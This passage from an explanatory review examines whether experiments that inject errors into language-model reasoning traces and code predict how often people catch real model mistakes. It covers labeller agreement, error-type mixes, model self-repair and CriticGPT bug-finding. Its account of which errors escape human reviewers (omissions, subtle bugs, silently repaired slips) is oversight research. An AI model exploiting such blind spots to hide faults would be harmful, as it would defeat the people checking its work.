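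Lee and colleagues studied what happens to errors in such traces. Language models split each trace into steps, identified the role of each step, such as planning or calculation, and linked it to the earlier steps it used. One of these models also judged whether each step was correct. The researchers could then follow the links to see whether a faulty step contributed to the final answer.

In traces from three reasoning models, the faulty steps divided as follows:

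| What happened to the error | Share of faulty steps |
|---|---|
| It did not connect to the final answer | 79.6% |
| It connected to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |
| It connected to a correct final answer | 6.0% |

A long version of the pencil trace might contain 6 × 14 = 64, then "wait, that's too low", then 84, and finally the correct answer of 15. Nothing later depends on the 64. Under the physics study's rule, that error would still be the first-error step, even if a different mistake near the end made the final answer wrong.

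These percentages depend on automatic labels. When people checked 153 of the steps labelled as errors, they judged 61.4% to be clearly errors, 19.0% somewhat erroneous and 19.6% not errors. If those rates hold throughout, about two-thirds of the clear errors would still be unconnected to the answer, even if every doubtful or mistaken label was on an unconnected step (own calculation). The links are also uncertain, and a missing link can make an error look unused. The automatic links matched human ones only moderately well, with an F1 of 0.65 for the best model tested, where 1 is a perfect match.

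Errors seem to matter more in short solutions. In the physics study, 83 of the 107 traces with errors (78%) ended in a wrong answer. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which count individual steps, but a numbered solution has far less room for mistakes that don't affect the answer.

Long traces also contain false statements that aren't mistakes. A model may write "suppose each class gets 20 pencils", calculate that the classes would need 80, and conclude that 20 is too many because only 60 remain. A labeller who reads only the assumption could mark it as a false claim. Lee and colleagues found 161 passages where a model refuted an assumption in this way, and more than 2,500 where it worked through a series of alternatives.

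Labellers are less likely to agree on the first wrong step when a trace has several errors, even if every error is clear-cut. Suppose two labellers each notice 70% of errors, independently, never mark a sound step as wrong, and name the first error they notice. When both name a step, they name the same one every time if the trace has one error, 64% of the time if it has two, and 54% if it has five (own calculation). They would never disagree about whether a particular step is wrong, so they name different steps only when one of them overlooks an earlier error that the other noticed.

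Models disagree about the first error too. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked three language models to find the first wrong step in solutions with wrong answers. All three named the same step 51% of the time, and their answers were within one step of each other 74% of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any model named. That makes sense if the other models missed an error, but it gives the wrong label if the earliest answer was a false alarm.

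Labellers could instead mark every error in a long trace and record which ones affect the answer. Lee and colleagues argue that evaluations of reasoning should track how errors spread. This would separate corrected errors from those that make the solution wrong, but labellers would have to agree on what each step depends on as well as whether it is true. In a smaller sample of 31 traces, people agreed closely on these dependencies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92. Those annotators weren't also looking for errors, and they all worked from the same division of each trace into steps.

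## Whether results on injected errors carry over to real mistakes

Even experts often disagree about where a model's own mistake begins, so researchers who want a clear answer key usually inject errors. But injected errors may be easier or harder for people to find than natural ones. The most direct comparison with human readers used computer code rather than reasoning traces, and most other evidence comes from tests of models.

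### What researchers gain by injecting errors

Lim and colleagues injected errors partly because natural errors are hard to keep the same across formats. A model that writes 6 × 14 = 64 in a Plan-and-Solve trace may multiply correctly in a Least-to-Most trace and make a different mistake, or none. Comparing the two formats would then also mean comparing different errors.

Injection also provides a matching clean trace for each altered one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* started from 720 correct solutions and used each in its original form and in four versions with different alterations. All five versions address the same problem and share much of the same wording. If a reader consistently flags an altered version more often than the original, the alteration must be the reason.

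Natural errors rarely come with such a match, because models make most of their mistakes on hard problems. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on hard problems, 60 of them faulty, and 100 on easy problems, 10 of them faulty. A reader who flags every trace on a hard problem, without reading the steps, has a hit rate of 86% (60 of 70) and a false-alarm rate of 31% (40 of 130). Those rates give a d' of 1.6, whereas the same reader would have a d' of 0 on matched traces.

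Researchers can also choose the type of error and where to put it. Park and colleagues had a model pick out sentences that the verdict depended on. They then either deleted one to create an omission or rewrote one to deny its main claim, which created a contradiction.

Edits like these can go wrong. In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample of altered traces and found an unintended one in 3.3%. They also report checking all 800 clean traces and replacing any that contained one of the three types of error. This makes it less likely that real faults explain the 27% false-alarm rate for opposed verdicts, though the researchers did the checking themselves.

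### Models make a different mix of errors

Zhou and colleagues divided their altered solutions equally among nine error types, and Park and colleagues did the same with three. Models' own mistakes aren't spread so evenly. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) put wrong numbers into GPT-4's solutions to math word problems, and also examined 74 traces in which GPT-4 had made its own mistakes. Only 7 of the 74 contained calculation errors of the kind they had injected. They reasonably call this preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but the other 67 traces had some other kind of mistake.

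Park and colleagues made a similar comparison for moral judgements. They collected explanations from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions were the most common type, at roughly 56% to 68% depending on the model, and were also the hardest for people to detect.

If we know how often people detect each type, we can estimate their hit rate for any mix:

hit rate = (share of type 1 × hit rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × hit rate for type 2) + …

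For verdicts that matched the majority view, the hit rate was 46% in the experiment, which used equal shares of omissions, contradictions and hallucinations. If omissions made up 80% of the errors, and contradictions and hallucinations 10% each, the hit rate would be 0.8 × 31% + 0.1 × 55% + 0.1 × 51% = 35%. The table shows the hit rate for other mixes, always with the remainder split equally between contradictions and hallucinations (own calculations).

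| Share of omissions | Basis | Hit rate, matching verdict | Hit rate, opposed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Equal mix, as in the experiment | 46% | 69% |
| 56% | Lowest share in the model profile | 41% | 62% |
| 68% | Highest share in the model profile | 38% | 58% |
| 80% | Hypothetical | 35% | 54% |

Reweighting assumes that people notice natural errors of each type as often as injected ones. If they noticed only 20% of natural omissions instead of 31%, the hit rate for matching verdicts in the 68% row would fall from 38% to 31%. Reweighting also assumes that each faulty trace contains only one type of error.

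The profile itself is uncertain. The paper describes the 56% to 68% as a share of all the traces profiled, but it reports an overall error rate of only 23% for GPT-5.2, so these figures are more likely shares of the errors found, and the table treats them that way. GPT-5.2 also judged its own traces as well as the other models'. A judging prompt that listed the error types flagged 20% of clean traces in testing, so the 23% error rate could include many false alarms. However, two people who reviewed a sample of the profiled traces agreed with 92% of the classifications.

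The mix of errors can even change which of two displays comes out ahead. In this invented example, display A helps more with calculation errors and display B with omissions:

| | Calculation errors found | Omissions found | Hit rate, equal mix | Hit rate, 80% omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Display B | 70% | 40% | 55% | 46% |

A would do better in an experiment with an equal mix of error types, but B would be better for checking a model whose mistakes are mostly omissions. Zhou and colleagues had too few answers per error type to rule out such a reversal.

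### Errors that are too obvious or too well hidden

Two errors of the same type can differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used a program to replace the result of an equation in GSM8K solutions. One altered solution contains 9 × 4 = 15, and another contains $40 − $7 = $89. A reader could reject the second without doing the subtraction, because taking $7 from $40 can't leave more than $40. Current models are unlikely to make either mistake.

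Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered more often from large numerical errors than from small ones. They inserted a wrong number into its reasoning and let it continue. Depending on the set of problems, GPT-4 still reached the right answer 73% to 79% of the time when the number was too large by 1, and 94% to 100% of the time when it was too large by 101. People who judge steps by plausibility would probably also notice 6 × 14 = 185 more often than 6 × 14 = 85.

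Researchers can also make errors unusually hard to find. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors added bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked them to check that a model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A hit rate on errors chosen this way partly reflects how hard the contractors tried to hide them.

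Results on injected errors may not carry over to real mistakes even when the mix of error types is realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models to correct themselves using traces with inserted errors followed by corrections. The inserted errors covered the overall distribution of real ones, yet the models reliably learned to correct only inserted errors and failed to correct their own, which depended on the context. For example, a model might multiply correctly in most problems but go wrong whenever a problem states the quantities in an unusual order. An experimenter who inserts multiplication errors at random would match how often the model makes them, but not the problems in which it makes them.

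This was an experiment in training models, so it doesn't show that people would find one kind of error harder to detect than the other. But it weakens the assumption behind reweighting, that errors of the same type are interchangeable.

### Models often repair inserted errors

A model that makes a mistake while writing a trace can still detect it a few lines later, but it can't respond to an error that researchers add after the trace is finished. To see how often models detect errors as they write, several groups have inserted an error partway through a trace, deleted the rest and let the model continue.

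Yee and colleagues compared three kinds of inserted error in GPT-4's solutions. The table shows how often the model still reached the right answer across four sets of word problems. The pencil examples are invented.

| Inserted error | Example | Right answer reached |
|---|---|---|
| A number copied wrongly from earlier text | "16 pencils per box", when the problem says 14 | 95–99% |
| A new result calculated wrongly | 6 × 14 = 64 | 74–79% |
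| A wrong result that a later step repeats | 6 × 14 = 64, then 64 − 24 | 26–54% |

GPT-4 could correct a miscopied number by looking back at the problem. Once a wrong result had appeared twice, it looked more like an established fact, and the model often accepted it.

The strongest recent models recover from simple errors much more reliably than GPT-4. Aravindan and Kejriwal had 13 models continue GSM8K solutions that stopped just after a calculation error. Ministral 3B, a very small model, was 58 percentage points less accurate than when it continued correct solutions. The drop was 7 points for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

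von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied nine open-weight models that write long traces before answering. They interrupted each trace at one of five points and added, among other things, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They then generated eight continuations, and counted a model as having recovered if at least five ended in the right answer. Recovery was close to perfect in most cases, though less so for the smallest model and for errors near the start. A wrong step made the traces of eight models 9% to 32% longer on average, and one model's nearly five times as long.

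These results probably overstate how often the models repair their own mistakes. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, but models make most of their natural errors on problems they find difficult. Another language model wrote the inserted steps, and some of them may not have been wrong. The paper's example of a "wrong" step is a true statement about the problem. The training experiment with inserted errors also suggests that a model can be good at correcting such errors and still miss its own.

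If a model often corrects simple slips, a trace in which it carries 6 × 14 = 64 through to a wrong answer is unusual for that model. Most natural errors left in its traces would be ones it didn't detect, and people may find these harder to notice too. If so, hit rates on simple injected errors would overstate how often people find real mistakes.

Repairs can also leave clues for the reader, because models often respond to an inserted error with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues classified about 15% of sentences in ordinary traces as expressing doubt. The share rose right after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. It fell to about 7% when another model paraphrased the reasoning. Experimenters who tidy up traces before showing them to people may therefore remove a useful signal. If they insert an error into a finished trace, the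 signal is missing because the model never responds to the error.

Models sometimes recover from an error without visibly correcting it. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, reached the right answer in 68% of GSM8K traces after Yee and colleagues had raised a number by 1, but visibly corrected the error in only 3%. In most of the others, it continued as if the right number had been there. The pencil trace would then read 6 × 14 = 85, followed by 84 − 24 = 60. Researchers create the same pattern when they inject an error and leave the later steps unchanged, so this design resembles what some models do when they silently recover. Recomputing the later steps instead imitates a model that carries the error forward. Researchers could use both versions and report the results separately.

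### Several errors, harder problems and readers who expect errors

Most injected traces contain one error, whereas a long natural trace may contain several. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of noticing each error, notices them independently, never flags a sound step and flags the first error they notice. With one error, the hit rate is 50% and every flag is at the right step. With three errors, the hit rate rises to 87.5%, but the reader still flags the first error only 50% of the time, so conditional localization falls from 100% to 57%. Experiments with single errors could therefore underestimate how often people flag natural traces and overestimate how often those flags point to the first error.

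The problems in these experiments also tend to be easy. Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 solved in every format, and Zhou and colleagues used grade-school mathematics. A student can redo every step of such a solution, but most readers can't do that for problems a current model is likely to get wrong. Even the experts who labelled ProcessBench agreed less often as the problems got harder. Injecting errors into solutions to harder problems would help, if experts first confirmed that the original solutions were correct.

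The format and display experiments also had far more errors than a good model would make on such problems. Hits and false alarms could therefore both be lower in ordinary use.

Participants also know to look for errors. Park and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning contained one, and excluded anyone who finished in under 60 seconds. The median time for the whole task was 6.8 minutes. Someone using a model at work may skim a trace for a few seconds without looking for errors, and would probably miss more.

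Using mostly wrong traces and telling people to find the mistake would also be faults in an experiment with natural errors. Researchers can fix both and still inject errors, by mixing a few altered traces into a larger number of clean ones and giving readers another task, such as deciding whether to use the answer.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues compared how human reviewers did on inserted and natural errors in code. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and consult reference manuals. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to find problems, also wrote reviews. Other contractors then rated all the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

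Some of the code contained bugs that contractors had inserted. The rest contained natural bugs, from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds differ considerably, so people's hit rate on one can't be used as an estimate of their hit rate on the other.

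This doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easier to find, because a person had already caught the natural bugs used in this experiment. Suppose that half of a model's bugs are obvious, with a 90% chance that any given reviewer will find each one, and half are well hidden, with a 10% chance. A reviewer would find 50% of the bugs. But among the bugs that one reviewer has already found, there are nine obvious ones for every hidden one, so a second reviewer would find 82% of them (own calculation). Any collection of natural errors that depends on people noticing them is biased toward easy ones in the same way, including the traces that experts label.

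OpenAI's data suggest that people overlook many naturally occurring problems. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its comments substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate test without such comments, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only examples where CriticGPT reported a problem.

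Some findings held for both inserted and natural bugs. Contractors preferred the models' reviews to human reviews more than 80% of the time when the bugs were inserted and 63% of the time when they were natural. With both kinds, reviewer models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more of the bugs that were actually there.

The ranking of CriticGPT and ChatGPT may have reversed between inserted and natural bugs. A basic version of CriticGPT missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its reviews of natural bugs could be less comprehensive. But for inserted bugs, raters judged whether a review caught one particular bug, while for natural bugs they judged whether it left out any clear and severe problem. ChatGPT had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training, the basic CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too.

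On natural bugs, people working alone made far fewer invented or trivial complaints than the models did, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. The paper doesn't give the same comparison for inserted bugs. All the code in both sets contained a known bug, so the results can't show how often reviewers would reject correct code.

Training on inserted bugs also helped CriticGPT with natural ones. Models trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds, according to automated ratings. By contrast, training on inserted errors didn't carry over in the failed attempt to teach self-correction. The tasks differ in at least two ways: CriticGPT reviewed finished code rather than its own unfinished reasoning, and people wrote its inserted bugs and tried to make them subtle.

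An automatic method for labelling faulty reasoning steps also kept its advantage on natural errors. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that decides which statements in a trace are true, and evaluates it mainly on artificially corrupted traces. On natural traces from a small model, the method labelled 92% of statements correctly for logic puzzles and 86% for common-sense questions, compared with 74% and 59% for an alternative method. Both methods are automatic, however, and people may respond differently to natural errors.

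### Which claims injected errors can support

Injected errors are best used to compare displays. When Zhou and colleagues compared a graph with plain text, both groups read solutions from the same altered set. Unusually obvious errors would have been obvious to both groups, so they can't explain why the graph readers found more. The same argument applies to comparisons between readers, such as students and experts, if they see the same traces under the same conditions.

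A comparison between displays may not carry over from injected errors to real mistakes if a display helps more with some kinds of error than others. A panel listing the quantities in a problem helps people notice a false premise, but may not help them much with a bad inference. If the injected errors are very obvious, everyone finds them, and a useful display appears to make no difference. Reporting results separately for each error type, and for easy and hard errors, would show how widely a display's advantage holds.

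False-alarm rates depend less on how realistic the injected errors are, because they are measured on clean traces, which contain only what the model originally wrote. The rates would still change if errors became rarer, the traces longer or the problems harder. Crude injected errors might also teach readers to ignore smaller oddities in clean traces.

Experiments with injected errors can't show how often people will catch a model's real mistakes. Even among these experiments, hit rates ranged from 46% for moral judgements with matching verdicts to 94% in the six-format experiment, because the tasks, errors and reading conditions differed. Reweighting the results can adjust for the mix of error types, but not for how well hidden the errors are or how carefully people read.

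We also can't safely treat these hit rates as an upper limit for real mistakes. That would require evidence that injected errors are easier to find than natural ones, but in the code experiment they were harder to find than the natural bugs that people had already caught.

A more direct test would show the same readers injected and natural errors in traces from the same model, with both kinds appearing equally often and on problems of similar difficulty. The natural errors would have to include ones that people tend to miss, so human labels alone wouldn't be enough. For some logic puzzles, a program can check every step instead. Researchers could pair each natural error with an injected one of the same type at a similar point in the trace, then compare hit rates and test whether the display that works better for injected errors also works better for natural ones.
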